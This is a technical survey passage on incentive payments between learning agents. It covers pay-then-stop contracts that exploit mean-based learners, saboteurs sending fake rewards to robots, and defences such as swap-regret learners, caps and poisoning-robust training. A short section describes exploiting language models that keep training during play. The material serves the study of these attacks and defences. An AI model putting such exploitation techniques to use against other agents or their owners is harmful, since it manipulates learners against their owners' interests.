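In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium because each player always earns 1 more by defecting. Each term in Monderer and Tennenholtz's formula is therefore 1, and the price of mutual cooperation is 2 per round, which is also what Ivanov and colleagues' designer had to pay.

The gap between total payments in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the stag hunt grows with time. Over 10,000 rounds, the mediator pays about 20,000 to keep both players cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but at most 3,000 to steer both players to stag in the stag hunt. Over 100 million rounds, it pays about 200 million in the Prisoner's Dilemma and at most 3 million in the stag hunt. If the mediator stops paying in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the learners drift back to defection, though perhaps slowly enough to give a payer a reason to stop on purpose.

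All this assumes that a player simply picks an action in each round. A player that can respond to its partner's earlier actions is playing a larger game, in which cooperation can be part of an equilibrium. Two tit-for-tat players, for example, may have no reason to defect if they expect to keep meeting. A mediator could then aim for that equilibrium and phase out its payments.

The players can also do without an outside payer by giving each other a permanent share of their rewards. Willis and colleagues calculate the largest share $s$ that players can keep for themselves while still making cooperation the best choice whatever the others do. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, cooperating lowers a player's own reward by 1 and raises its partner's by 2. After sharing, the player loses $s$ and gains $2(1-s)$, so cooperation is at least as good as defection if

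$$2(1-s) \ge s, \qquad s \le \tfrac{2}{3}$$

Each player therefore has to give up at least a third of its reward. If both cooperate, the transfers cancel and each still gets −1. But the transfers have to continue, because a player that kept its whole reward would again gain 1 by defecting.

The share that players must give up can rise steeply in larger groups. Suppose there are ten players and the benefit of 2 from each player's cooperation is spread evenly over the other nine. Each player can then keep only 2/11 of its reward, or about 18%. If the whole benefit goes to a single neighbour instead, each player can keep two thirds, as long as it gives the rest to the player whose cooperation benefits it.

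Sharing rewards does not solve this section's stag hunt. The game falls outside Willis and colleagues' definition of a social dilemma, which requires cooperation to raise the total reward whatever the others do. A player that switches from hare to stag while its partner hunts hare lowers the total from 1 to 0.5. If each player kept a share $s$ of its own reward, the lone stag hunter would get $0.5(1-s)$, which is less than the 0.5 it could get by hunting hare unless both players gave away everything. The mediator's promise works here because the money comes from outside the game, and the mediator has to pay out much only while the players are still learning.

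## Paying a learner and then stopping

A recipient that has learned to work for pay keeps working for a while after the pay ends. A giver that knows how slowly the recipient reacts can pay until the recipient works reliably, then stop and collect free work until the recipient adjusts. Guruganesh and colleagues studied this scheme for contracts that pay a share of the value produced. They calculated the giver's exact gain and proved that no other schedule of shares earns the giver more against a common class of learners.

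### Three levels of effort

In their example, a recipient works on a project that either succeeds or fails. A success is worth 1 to the giver and a failure is worth nothing. The recipient chooses how hard to work.

| Effort | Cost to the recipient | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Moderate | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| Full | 1/2 | 1 |

The giver sees only whether the project succeeded, and it pays the recipient a share $\alpha$ of each success. Moderate effort adds $\alpha/2$ to the recipient's expected pay and costs 1/6, so it is better than no effort if $\alpha$ is above 1/3. Going from moderate to full effort adds another $\alpha/2$ but costs another 1/3, so it is worthwhile only if $\alpha$ is above 2/3.

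A giver that never changes the share should set it just above one of these thresholds, because anything more is wasted. It keeps two thirds of a project that succeeds half the time if the share is 1/3, or one third of a project that always succeeds if the share is 2/3, so it earns 1/3 per round either way. The recipient gets 0 from the lower share and 1/6 from the higher one.

Suppose the game lasts 1,200 rounds and the recipient is mean-based, so it chooses its effort based on accumulated payoffs. The giver pays slightly more than 2/3 for the first 600 rounds and nothing after that. The table shows what the recipient would have earned so far by using each level of effort in every round.

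| After round | None | Moderate | Full | Giver's actual total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| 700 | 0 | 83 | 50 | 250 |
| 900 | 0 | 50 | −50 | 350 |
| 1,200 | 0 | 0 | −200 | 500 |

While the pay lasts, moderate and full effort both earn about 1/6 per round, with full effort slightly ahead because the share is just above 2/3. Once the pay stops, full effort loses 1/2 per round and moderate effort loses 1/6, so the recipient drops to moderate effort almost immediately. It stays there for the rest of the game because moderate effort began the unpaid phase 100 ahead of doing nothing, and that lead lasts 600 rounds.

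The giver ends with 500, or 5/12 per round, compared with 400 from the best constant share. The recipient earned 100 in the first half and lost all of it in the second. (A real mean-based learner shifts gradually near each crossing point, so these totals are approximate, but the error per round vanishes as the game gets longer.)

The recipient has lost nothing overall compared with the no-transfer baseline, where it would never work and would also earn 0. But it is 1/6 per round worse off than with a constant share of 2/3, and it spent half the game working at a loss. It was also manipulable in Hartline's sense, since the giver earned more than its Stackelberg value of 1/3.

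The formal definition of a mean-based learner allows some slack. Over $T$ rounds, if one action's accumulated payoff trails another's by more than $\gamma T$, the learner must play the trailing action with probability at most $\gamma$, where $\gamma$ shrinks to zero as $T$ grows. Exponential weights fits this definition, as does follow the perturbed leader, which adds a random amount to each action's accumulated payoff and plays the action with the highest total. EXP3, a relative of exponential weights for learners that see only the payoff of the action they took, fits a slightly adjusted version.

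### Why the trick needs a third action

The same trick gains the giver nothing in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose a defecting giver pays 1.5 for cooperation for 600 rounds. Cooperating then earns the recipient 0.5 more per round than defecting, so cooperation builds up a lead of 300. When the payments stop, cooperating loses 1 per round, and the recipient stops cooperating after another 300 rounds. Over the 900 rounds, the giver paid 900 and received 0 from the game, an average of −1 per round. It could have averaged almost the same by paying 1.01 throughout.

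Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, prove that this holds generally. If a no-regret learner has only two actions, its opponent cannot get more than the Stackelberg value per round in the long run.

With three actions, the recipient can move to one that takes less effort but is still useful to the giver. Moderate effort's lead of 100 came entirely from rounds in which the recipient was working at full effort. Its records correctly show that moderate effort would have been well rewarded in those rounds, but they are a poor guide to whether it would be now.

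### Why the giver should pay first

After n rounds, an action's accumulated payoff is n times its average payoff per round, which is the average share offered so far times the action's chance of success, minus the action's cost. A mean-based recipient therefore behaves as though the current offer were the average of all past offers. In the example, that average stays near 2/3 until round 600 and then falls to 1/3 by round 1,200, although the actual offer after round 600 is zero.

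Guruganesh and colleagues prove that, among all schedules of linear contracts, the best one against a mean-based learner pays a fixed share for some time and then pays nothing. They call this a free-fall contract. To prove the result, they convert any other schedule to this form step by step, never reducing the giver's profit.

A numerical example illustrates one of the steps. Suppose the giver pays 2/3 for only 300 rounds and then 2/9 for the remaining 900, so that the average payment again ends at 1/3. The recipient makes full effort for the first 300 rounds and moderate effort after that, and the giver earns 450. Now suppose the giver replaces the 900 rounds at 2/9 with 300 rounds at 2/3 followed by 600 rounds at nothing. The average still ends at 1/3, but it stays at 2/3 for another 300 rounds, and a tiny extra payment gets full effort throughout them. That produces 150 more successes,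 and the giver keeps a third of each, which raises its total by 50 to 500.

Repeating this step moves all the payments to the start. Schedules that gradually raise the recipient's effort don't help either, because some constant share always does at least as well. The best free-fall contract starts at one of the recipient's thresholds and lets the average fall to the same threshold or a lower one, so the giver can find it by checking every such pair of thresholds. The giver can also fix the whole schedule in advance, because adapting it to the recipient's actions would not raise the profit the giver can guarantee against every mean-based learner.

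The result extends to projects with many possible outcomes if the giver starts with any list of payments and only scales the whole list up or down. If the giver can change each payment separately, free fall is not always best. Guruganesh and colleagues used a computer search to find a game with four actions and four outcomes in which the giver earns at most 0.753 per round with free fall and at least 0.764 with another schedule. They left open whether any algorithm can find the best schedule in general.

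### When both sides gain

In the three-effort example, the giver's extra profit came with no benefit to the recipient. The recipient can benefit in other cases, such as a project that has some value to the giver even if the recipient makes no effort.

| Effort | Cost to the recipient | Value to the giver |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 |
| Moderate | 1.4 | 3 |
| Full | 6.8 | 9 |

The recipient needs a share of 0.7 to make moderate effort and 0.9 to make full effort. The giver would keep 0.9 per round in either case, so the giver's best constant contract is to pay nothing, which leaves the giver with 1 and the recipient with 0.

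Suppose instead that the giver pays slightly more than 0.9 for 700 rounds and nothing for the next 200. In the paid phase, the giver keeps 0.9 per round and the recipient nets 1.3. In the unpaid phase, a mean-based recipient makes moderate effort, so the giver gains 3 per round and the recipient loses 1.4. By round 900, the giver has 1,230 and the recipient has 630. If the giver had never paid, they would have 900 and 0.

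Because the recipient works unpaid at the end, it is worthwhile for the giver to fund full effort at the start, which would not be true under any constant share. Guruganesh and colleagues prove that in a family of games with $n$ actions, the best free-fall contract multiplies the combined reward by a factor proportional to $n$, compared with the best constant contract, and the recipient's own reward by a factor proportional to $\log n$. The result still holds after small changes to the payoffs, so it does not depend on their exact values.

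Learners fare worse in auctions. *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2024) describes earlier work in which a seller can take the whole surplus from a bidder that uses such a learning rule.

### When the giver doesn't know the last round

The giver has to know how long the game will last. In the three-effort example, it gets ahead of the constant contract only in the unpaid half. If the game continues past round 1,200, the giver can resume paying slightly more than 1/3, which keeps the average from falling further. It then earns 1/3 per round, the same as under the constant contract, so its lead stays at 100 while both totals grow.

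| Game ends after round | Pay, stop, resume at 1/3 | Constant share | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 200 | 200 | 0% |
| 900 | 350 | 300 | 17% |
| 1,200 | 500 | 400 | 25% |
| 2,400 | 900 | 800 | 12.5% |
| 12,000 | 4,100 | 4,000 | 2.5% |

A cleverer schedule could spread the giver's lead over more end dates, but it could not keep a fixed percentage lead forever. Guruganesh and colleagues treat the average past share as a stock that the giver builds up and then runs down, and the giver beats the constant contract only while running it down.

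In this example, the bound implies that the giver can guarantee a lead of a fraction $\varepsilon$ at every possible end date only if the latest date is at most $e^{1/(2\varepsilon)}$ times the earliest. That factor is about 148 for a 10% lead and about 7 for a 25% lead. The true limits may be tighter. But if the giver could have gained from a known end date, it can guarantee some small lead by choosing at random among schedules, however wide the range of dates.

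An uncertain end date protects the recipient only if the giver is uncertain too, and a giver that can leave whenever it likes knows when the game will end.

### A learner that quits when the pay stops

A recipient can protect itself by using a no-swap-regret learning rule. In the three-effort example, the mean-based recipient has no regret in the ordinary sense, because it ended with 0 and no single level of effort would have earned more. But if it had switched to no effort wherever it used moderate effort, and changed nothing else, it would have saved 1/6 in each of about 600 unpaid rounds, or 100 in total. This total is its swap regret, and it grows in proportion to the length of the game. A no-swap-regret learner's swap regret must grow more slowly than that.

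Hartline describes a standard way to build such a learner, due to Blum and Mansour. The learner runs a separate copy of a no-regret algorithm for each action. In each round, every copy recommends what to play, and the learner sets its probabilities so that the chance of consulting a copy equals the chance of playing that copy's action. Each copy then receives the payoffs of all the actions, scaled by that probability.

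When the pay stops in the example, the copy for full effort has data from 600 paid rounds, and it soon recommends moderate effort. The copy for moderate effort has hardly any data from paid rounds. Moderate effort now loses 1/6 per round while doing nothing loses 0, so this copy recommends doing nothing. The copy for doing nothing keeps recommending the same, and the learner quits. A giver that stops paying after round 600 would end with little more than 200, about half of what a constant share would have earned it.

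Deng and colleagues prove that, in any two-player game of this kind, an opponent of a no-swap-regret learner cannot average more than its Stackelberg value per round in the long run. Hartline's version of the proof groups the rounds by the learner's action. Within each group, that action is close to the best reply to the opponent's average behaviour. The opponent therefore earns about as much as it could by committing to that average behaviour, and no commitment can earn it more than the Stackelberg value.

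*Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (Mansour, Mohri and colleagues, 2022) shows that if a learning rule does not keep swap regret low, there is some game in which an opponent can keep getting more than its Stackelberg value. The paper's construction may give the opponent a great many actions, so such a rule could still be safe in a particular small game.

### Choosing a rule before meeting the giver

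The safer rule can also reduce the recipient's reward. In the example where both sides gained, a no-swap-regret recipient would quit as soon as the pay stopped. The giver would anticipate this and never pay, so the recipient would get 0 instead of 0.7 per round. Whether a recipient is better off being manipulable therefore depends on the giver it faces.

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues ask which rule a learner should commit to if it knows its own payoffs but not its opponent's. One rule dominates another if it earns the learner at least as much against every possible opponent and clearly more against some. A rule is Pareto-optimal if no other rule dominates it. Every no-swap-regret rule is Pareto-optimal, but in large classes of games exponential weights is not, so a learner using it could switch to a rule that does better against some opponents and no worse against any.

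Each learning rule has a menu of long-run outcomes that an opponent can bring about, and the opponent picks its favourite. All no-swap-regret rules have the same menu. The menu of every other no-regret rule includes those same outcomes and possibly others. An extra outcome may harm the learner or benefit it, as the 90% contract did.

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues find that a no-regret rule whose menu is a polytope (a shape with flat sides) is Pareto-optimal exactly when the menu's worst outcomes for the learner are the same as those on the no-swap-regret menu. They suggest designing a rule by starting from the no-swap-regret menu and adding outcomes that are good for the learner. In many cases, the rule that dominates exponential weights has one of these enlarged menus and is not a no-swap-regret rule.

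*Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2025) turns this into a procedure for a learner that can list its possible opponents and their probabilities. A computer can find the best no-regret rule for that list in a reasonable time. Under this rule, the learner offers each type of opponent a particular outcome and switches to no-swap-regret play if the opponent departs from it. Finding the best rule appears to be much harder if the rule doesn't have to be no-regret.

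### Slow protection and more complicated games

The guarantee against manipulation applies only in the long run, which can take a very large number of rounds. In an example from Hartline, the learner can do its opponent a favour worth 1, or decline and gain a tiny amount $\varepsilon$. The opponent's Stackelberg value is 0, because a learner that responds perfectly always declines. But a learner with an average swap regret of $r$ may do the favour in a fraction $r/\varepsilon$ of rounds.

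If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01 and swap regret is still 0.005, the opponent can be getting 0.5 per round. Hartline's bound on the swap regret of a good algorithm with $k$ actions and payoffs up to 1 is $2\sqrt{(k\ln k)/n}$ after $n$ rounds. With two actions, the bound takes about 55,000 rounds to fall to 0.01. Until then, the learner could do the favour every time without violating the bound. An algorithm tuned to the tiny stakes would learn faster, but a learner that also faces larger stakes may not be able to use that tuning.

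In games with hidden information or several stages, low swap regret is not clearly defined. Suppose a learner makes two yes-or-no decisions and says yes to each half the time. It might be alternating between "yes to both" and "no to both", or between "yes to only the first" and "yes to only the second". A rule for replacing one plan with another can give different results in the two cases, although the learner's average behaviour is the same.

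Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2025) propose a measure called profile swap regret in *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games*. They consider every way of splitting the record of play into pairs of strategies, one for each player. For each split, they calculate how much the learner could have gained by playing its best response to the other player's strategy in each pair. Profile swap regret is the smallest of these amounts. A learner in such a game is safe from manipulation exactly when its average profile swap regret goes to zero.

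They also give efficient algorithms whose total profile swap regret over $T$ rounds grows only in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$. But calculating profile swap regret from a record of play is NP-hard, so there is probably no fast general method. An owner can therefore install a learner that provably keeps this regret low, but may be unable to calculate a different learner's regret from its logs.

### Two safe learners that are not safe together

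All these guarantees are for one learner and one opponent. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (Collina, Fullerton and colleagues, 2026) showed that an opponent can manipulate two learners jointly even though each has no swap regret.

In each round of their example, the opponent and two learners each pick 0 or 1. A learner earns 1 if it matches the opponent, and the opponent earns 1 if the learners differ from each other. In terms of payments, the opponent is a giver that decides which action will earn a minted reward of 1 that round, and it profits when exactly one of its two recipients receives the reward.

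Both learners use the construction by Blum and Mansour with exponential weights. They see the same history, so they always have the same probability $p$ of playing 1, but they make their random choices separately. They differ with probability

$$2p(1-p)$$

which is largest, at one half, when $p$ is exactly one half. The opponent therefore wants to keep both learners as undecided as possible.

If it always plays 1, both learners soon do the same, and it earns almost nothing. If it tosses a fair coin each round, it does much better, but after 10,000 tosses one side is typically ahead by about 100 by chance. At the example's learning rate of $1/\sqrt{T}$, this lead makes each learner choose that side about 62% of the time. The learners then differ in only 47% of rounds.

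The opponent can avoid this by alternating 0, 1, 0, 1. The counts of 0s and 1s then never differ by more than one, so both learners keep their probability of playing each action within a quarter of a percentage point of 50% for all 10,000 rounds. The opponent earns at least 0.49999 per round. Each learner matches it about half the time and could not have done better with any fixed action or any swap. Learners that spotted the pattern could match it every time, but swap regret doesn't measure the failure to spot it.

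Collina and colleagues prove that alternating beats every fixed strategy, including every biased coin, by an amount per round that doesn't shrink as the game gets longer. The gap they prove is only about 0.00001 because the proof uses loose bounds. A rough calculation with the same formulas puts the gap between alternating and a fair coin closer to 0.015. The learners do no worse against alternation than against a fair coin, since they match either one half the time. The example therefore shows that the opponent can gain by changing its behaviour over time, which the guarantee was supposed to rule out, but it doesn't show that the learners are harmed.

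If the learners could share private random numbers, they could act as a single learner and the two-player theory would apply. But Collina and colleagues have in mind sellers on an online marketplace, who may not trust each other and may be legally forbidden to share information, so they designed algorithms for learners that choose separately. These algorithms give each learner no swap regret and also protect the group, but every learner has to know all the learners' payoffs and follow the same procedure. A further version preserves each learner's own guarantee if another learner departs from the procedure.

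The procedure also requires computing a Nash equilibrium of a new game in every round, which can take impractically long. Collina and colleagues prove that no general method can avoid this difficulty, because any fast way to protect separate learners in every game could also find approximate Nash equilibria quickly. Computer scientists doubt that a fast way to find them exists.

### Neural networks and language models

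The theorems apply to learners with a fixed list of actions and a proven bound on regret. A neural network trained by policy gradient usually has no such bound, so it may do worse than the recipient in the three-effort example, which ended where it began. LIO's partner in the one-sided Escape Room and the naive learner that faced M-FOS both did worse than that recipient.

The same goes for language models that keep training as they play. Garcia Segura and colleagues paired a copy of Gemma with a shaper, and the copy ended up earning far less than it would have by always defecting. The shaper offered cooperation rather than a reward transfer, but it followed much the same pattern, cooperating first and stopping later. Even an ordinary no-regret learner would have avoided most of that loss.

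Paying and then stopping may not be the best way to exploit language model agents, because the proof that it is optimal assumes the recipient weighs all past rounds equally. A language model that can read its contract might quit in the first unpaid round, or it might keep working because it was instructed to finish the job. Both a giver and an owner who wanted to protect the model would have to find out by experiment. In a simple repeated game, the owner could calculate the model's swap regret from the logs, but low regret against one giver would not guarantee low regret against the next.

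## A saboteur in the incentive channel

A saboteur may simply want the task to fail, whereas a giver that pays and then stops still wants the recipient to work, because its profit comes from that work. LIO agents have little protection against a saboteur because they cannot refuse payments. *PIMbot* (Nikkhoo, Li and colleagues, 2023) gave an early demonstration by putting one misbehaving robot among LIO agents.

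The experiments used small simulated wheeled robots in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Escape Room, and ran each game 10 times. Escape Room had three versions: two robots with one needed at the lever, four robots with two needed, and four with three needed.

| What the misbehaving robot does | What happened in Escape Room |
|---|---|
| Ignores the incentives it receives, but still pays others | The team solved the game sooner, and this robot earned more than the rest |
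| Sends the other robots a constant reward of 50 | Success collapsed after early exploration |
| Refuses to move | Success was zero, unless the team had a spare robot |
| Learns to minimise its own reward | Success collapsed, unless the team had a spare robot |

Ignoring incentives was selfish but not destructive. With one robot ignoring them, the two-robot team converged in 12,500 episodes instead of 20,000, and the four-robot team with two at the lever converged in 10,500 instead of 14,000. This is probably because a robot that doesn't respond to incentives for pulling the lever aims only for the door, so the team spends less time sorting out who does what. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that ignored incentives reached its best possible payoff of 0 by defecting while its partner cooperated, much as LIO did against an ordinary learner.

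The robot that refused to move stopped its team completely in two versions of Escape Room because the rules required every robot to do a job. One version had two robots, and the other had four, with three needed at the lever. No method could have succeeded in either. When only two of the four robots were needed at the lever, the other three were just enough to do every job, and they still reached the best total.

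The robot that minimised its own reward had much the same effect. The reward it minimises includes the incentives it receives, so rewarding it for pulling the lever teaches it not to pull. A LIO agent that mistook it for an ordinary learner would therefore shift its behaviour in the opposite direction from the one intended.

### Does a large constant reward stop learning?

Of these attacks, only the fake reward works by rewarding the robots. Nikkhoo and colleagues chose a value of 50 because it exceeds the task's top reward of 10. The robots had some success during roughly the first 1,800 episodes, while they were exploring, and then almost none.

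The paper's explanation is that 50 swamps every other part of the reward. The total is then about 50 whatever a robot does, so the policy gradient is zero and the policy stops changing. This confuses the size of the reward with the differences between rewards. If an episode has a fixed length, a constant $C$ adds the same amount to the return of every action, and its expected contribution to the policy gradient is

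$$\sum_a \pi(a)\, C\, \nabla \log \pi(a) = C\, \nabla \sum_a \pi(a) = C\, \nabla 1 = 0$$

The gradient from the task and from honest incentives keeps its full strength. The same is true in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the recipient's expected step depends on $p_C - p_D - 1$, so adding 50 to both payments does not change it.

The constant does add noise. Suppose the recipient cooperates half the time, and a defecting giver transfers a reward of 1.5 to it whenever it cooperates. The recipient estimates the slope of its reward from one action at a time, and a positive estimate moves it towards cooperation.

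| | Estimate after cooperating | Estimate after defecting | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the fake reward | −3 | 4 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| With 50 added | 97 | −96 | 0.5 | 96.5 |

The average is the same, but the learner would need about 760 times as many samples to estimate it equally well. The learner also now reinforces whatever it happens to do, so a few early accidents could lock it into a bad habit.

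The learner can easily fix this problem by subtracting its average reward of 48.25 before each update, which makes both estimates exactly 0.5. Altmann and colleagues prove a related result, that rescaling returns to mean zero and unit variance cancels a constant shift. But Yang and colleagues used plain policy gradient without such a correction in Escape Room, and Nikkhoo and colleagues reused their settings. Noise may therefore have done real damage in the robot experiment.

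The collapse also suggests that learning didn't stop, because robots whose policies froze near their random starting point would have kept escaping quite often. Two robots that keep choosing at random between the start, the lever and the door have a 2 in 9 chance of escaping at each step, or about 72% over five steps.

### Paying robots to stay in the room

In Yang and colleagues' version of Escape Room, an episode ends when an agent exits or after five steps, so its length varies. A payment at every step then no longer adds up to a constant, because a robot that helps to end the episode early gives up the remaining payments.

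The table shows this calculation for an honest robot, ignoring discounting. The calculation assumes that the other honest robots transfer a total reward of 2 for pulling the lever, that pulling it carries a penalty of 1, and that somebody exits in the same step.

| Saboteur's payment per step | Stay for five steps | Exit at once | Pull the lever at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 1.25 | 10.25 | 1.25 |
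| 2 | 10 | 12 | 3 |
| 50 | 250 | 60 | 51 |

With the fake reward of 50, staying earns a robot 190 more than leaving. A robot could get 260 by leaving on the last step, but the agents in this game observe positions and not the time, so they cannot learn to wait until then. The policy gradient here is large and points towards staying. Subtracting an average does not help, because the robot does collect more by staying.

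This analysis goes beyond what Nikkhoo and colleagues found, and their results do not separate the effect of noise from the effect of paying robots to stay. They report the fake reward only for Escape Room. Testing it in the Prisoner's Dilemma with a fixed number of rounds would remove the reason to stay but keep the noise. A second test would pay the whole amount once, at the start of each Escape Room episode. If the robots then learned to escape, the payment per step caused their earlier failure.

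The table also shows that 50 was far more than the attack needed. Anything above 0.25 per step makes staying better than pulling the lever, and the exit is useless unless someone pulls the lever.

### Exploration, a central exchange and spare robots

Nikkhoo and colleagues suggest several defences but did not test any. One is for the robots to keep exploring independently of the collaboration protocol. LIO agents already act at random some of the time, and at least 10% of the time in the two-player Escape Room. More exploration might help a robot break an accidental habit, but staying would still bring a reward of 250, and the robot would only learn this sooner. Learning from the task reward alone would not help either, since pulling the lever brings no reward without incentives.

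They also suggest a central unit that manages policies and reward exchanges. This unit could reject a payment of 50 or keep accounts, but every robot would have to trust it, and it could not detect a payment for the wrong action without information about which action was right. *MEDIATE* (2024) shows that agents can agree on the size of their incentives without a central unit, using a consensus procedure that keeps their data private. This makes a common limit easier to set, but agents would still have to enforce it against a member that ignores it.

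The best-supported suggestion is to design tasks that need fewer robots, because the team with a spare robot succeeded. However, Nikkhoo and colleagues showed this only for the robot that refused to move and the one that minimised its reward. A spare robot can replace a missing worker, but it doesn't protect against a fake reward that reaches all the honest robots, including the spare.

### Caps and funding

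A cap could prevent a reward transfer of 50, but the recipient or an exchange has to enforce it. LIO's cap of 2 is built into the sender's own incentive network, so a saboteur that replaces this network also removes the cap.

Even an enforced cap of 2 per step would only partly work. The table shows that exiting at once would again earn more than staying (12 versus 10), but pulling the lever would still earn less (3 versus 10). A limit on the total per episode is better, but a saboteur allowed 2 per episode could spread it out at 0.4 per step, so that staying would earn 2 and pulling the lever 1.4. To remove the incentive to linger, the rules would have to credit a robot that finishes early with the payments it would have received for the remaining steps.

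A cleverer saboteur would pay only for the wrong action, as the third party in the first section did by offering 0.6 for defection. No cap can screen out this payment, because it is no larger than an honest one. But caps do make the contest something like a vote, because the number of payers on each side matters. If pulling the lever costs 1 and everybody can pay at most 2 per decision, one honest payer cannot outbid one saboteur, but two can.

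If robots had to fund the incentives they send, a large attack would require far more reward than a robot can earn in an episode. Sending 50 per step to each of three robots for five steps would take 750, while a robot can earn at most 10. But subtracting 750 from the saboteur's reward would not stop it if its objective ignores reward, and the loss would further the objective of a robot that minimises its reward. The requirement only works as a hard budget, where transfers fail once the account is empty. A hard budget would still allow small attacks. Sending just over 0.25 per step to each of three robots takes about 3.75 per episode, so a saboteur that had escaped once could fund two more episodes of sabotage.

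Funding might also discourage honest payments, but the experiments that suggest this probably show the effect of treating giving as an ordinary action. *Emergent cooperation from mutual acknowledgment exchange in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Phan, Sommer and colleagues, 2024) and *Emergent Cooperation in Quantum Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Using Communication* (2026) both report that agents with funded gifts ended in mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the 2024 experiment, agents that gave from a replenishing budget also ended in mutual defection, which suggests that funding was not the cause.

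### Tests with unreliable agents

Phan and colleagues also ran one of the closest tests of a defence. In their protocol, MATE, an agent that is doing at least as well as it expected sends its neighbours a token worth 1. A neighbour replies with +1 if, counting the token, it is also doing at least as well as it expected, and with −1 if not. Each agent adds only the largest token and the lowest reply to its reward, so the protocol can raise its reward by at most 2 and lower it by at most 1 in a step, however many neighbours it has.

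In tests of a token-exchange protocol, one agent broke the protocol by not taking part at all, by sending no tokens, or by ignoring the replies. Over 20 runs of a four-player Coin Game, each kind of deviation reduced cooperation, but the group still did better than ordinary learners. In a 12-player version of Harvest, where agents exchange tokens only with those nearby, deviation made no visible difference.

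These agents withheld tokens or ignored replies, like PIMbot's selfish robot, and none sent a false reward. MATE's limits depend on every token having the same value. If one neighbour could send a token worth 50, the rule of taking the largest token would select it.

The team's tests of larger tokens suggest what might follow, although no agent in them was trying to sabotage anything. With tokens worth more than 1 in the Coin Game, a single agent often managed to "bribe" the others to move away and took the coins itself. With tokens of 4 in Harvest, where an apple is worth 1, most agents lost interest in apples because rewarding one another for doing nothing earned them more reward.

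Altmann and colleagues analysed dishonesty in DRIVE, their protocol for exchanging reward differences, but did not run experiments with dishonest agents. A defector that announces its reward still gets a penalty as long as at least one of its neighbours replies truthfully. They acknowledge that false replies are a weakness. DRIVE uses the lowest reply, so one false reply can harm a cooperator even if all its other neighbours are honest. A cooperator that earned −1 and received a false −50 would end up with −51.

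*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) describes research on threats between agents as understudied and fragmented, and work on defences against corrupted rewards fits that description. Other relevant work comes from neighbouring fields. One line of research studies cooperative teams whose members share estimates of the team's average reward, where a hostile member may send any value instead of an honest estimate.

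A common defence in these teams is to discard the highest and lowest values before averaging. *Resilient Consensus-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (2021) shows how this can fail. In its example, three honest agents earn 1, 2 and 3 in a certain state, so the true average is 2. A hostile agent keeps sending the same false estimate, and the others' estimates of the average end up above 3 even though they trim the extremes. A recipient that ignored the most extreme incentives might be misled in a similar way.

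In *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee and Panagou, 2026), agents forward one another's messages so that each agent can compare copies that arrived by different routes. If an attacker can corrupt only a limited number of transmissions per step and the network has enough overlapping routes, the agents provably learn the same thing as they would without an attack. But the proof assumes that every agent is honest and only the communication is corrupted. The method would catch somebody who changed a payment of 1 to 50 on the way, but not PIMbot's saboteur, because that robot sent 50 itself and every copy would agree.

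A different approach is to train the recipient to expect corruption. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025) trains a single learner alongside attackers that corrupt its rewards, with a separate attacker for each task, so that the learner improves as the attacks do. Applied to incentives, this would mean training recipients among both saboteurs that reward the wrong actions and saboteurs that send 50 to everybody. The recipients would also have to keep responding to honest incentives, since one that learned to distrust every incentive would be safe from sabotage, but other agents could no longer reward it for pulling the lever and expect it to respond.

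## Recipients that game the giver

A recipient can exploit a giver without transferring any reward itself. It refuses offers it would gain from accepting, until the giver overestimates how much it must offer. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how long the relationship lasts and how quickly the giver raises its offer.

### Holding out for 1.9

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the recipient gains from cooperating for any payment above 1, but suppose the giver doesn't know this. It offers 1.1 and raises the offer by 0.1 after every 50 rounds without cooperation. A recipient that refuses everything below 1.9 defects for 400 rounds, then gets 0.9 more per round than it would from mutual defection. The giver gets −1.9, still better than the −2 from mutual defection, so it has a reason to keep paying.

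By holding out for 400 rounds, the recipient gives up the 0.1 per round it could have had from the first offer, or 40 in total. After that it gets 0.8 more per round than under the first offer, so it recovers the loss in 50 rounds. The table shows the recipient's total gain over the baseline.

| Length of relationship | Accepts 1.1 at once | Holds out for 1.5 | Holds out for 1.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
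| 100 rounds | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 250 rounds | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| 450 rounds | 45 | 125 | 45 |
| 1,000 rounds | 100 | 400 | 540 |
| 10,000 rounds | 1,000 | 4,900 | 8,640 |

Over 10,000 rounds, the giver gains 960 from a recipient that holds out for 1.9, compared with 9,000 from one that accepts 1.1.

If the giver waits $N$ rounds before each increase of 0.1, holding out for a payment $p$ beats accepting the first offer when the relationship lasts more than $10N(p-1)$ rounds. The size of the first offer doesn't change this threshold. With a larger first offer, the recipient gives up more in each round it refuses but waits fewer rounds to reach $p$, and the two effects cancel. If the giver waits 500 rounds before each increase, holding out for 1.9 is worthwhile only when the relationship lasts more than 4,500 rounds.

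The giver could also commit to 1.1 and never raise it, so that refusing gains the recipient nothing. This works only if the recipient believes the commitment, and after a few refusals the giver will be tempted to offer more. A recipient that really loses 1.5 by cooperating will refuse a fixed offer of 1.1, although a payment of 1.75 would leave both sides better off.

### Imitating a recipient that needs more

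Araldo, Mayer and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Manipulation within Personalized Incentive Policies*, study a regulator that faces this choice. In one example, the regulator pays travellers to cycle. It has a list of profiles, such as keen cyclists and committed drivers, but cannot see which one fits a traveller. Before each trip, it picks the profile that makes the traveller's past choices most probable and offers the payment it has announced for that profile. It sets the payments to balance pollution against expense, so it offers less to keen cyclists, who would probably cycle anyway. A keen cyclist might therefore gain by passing for a committed driver.

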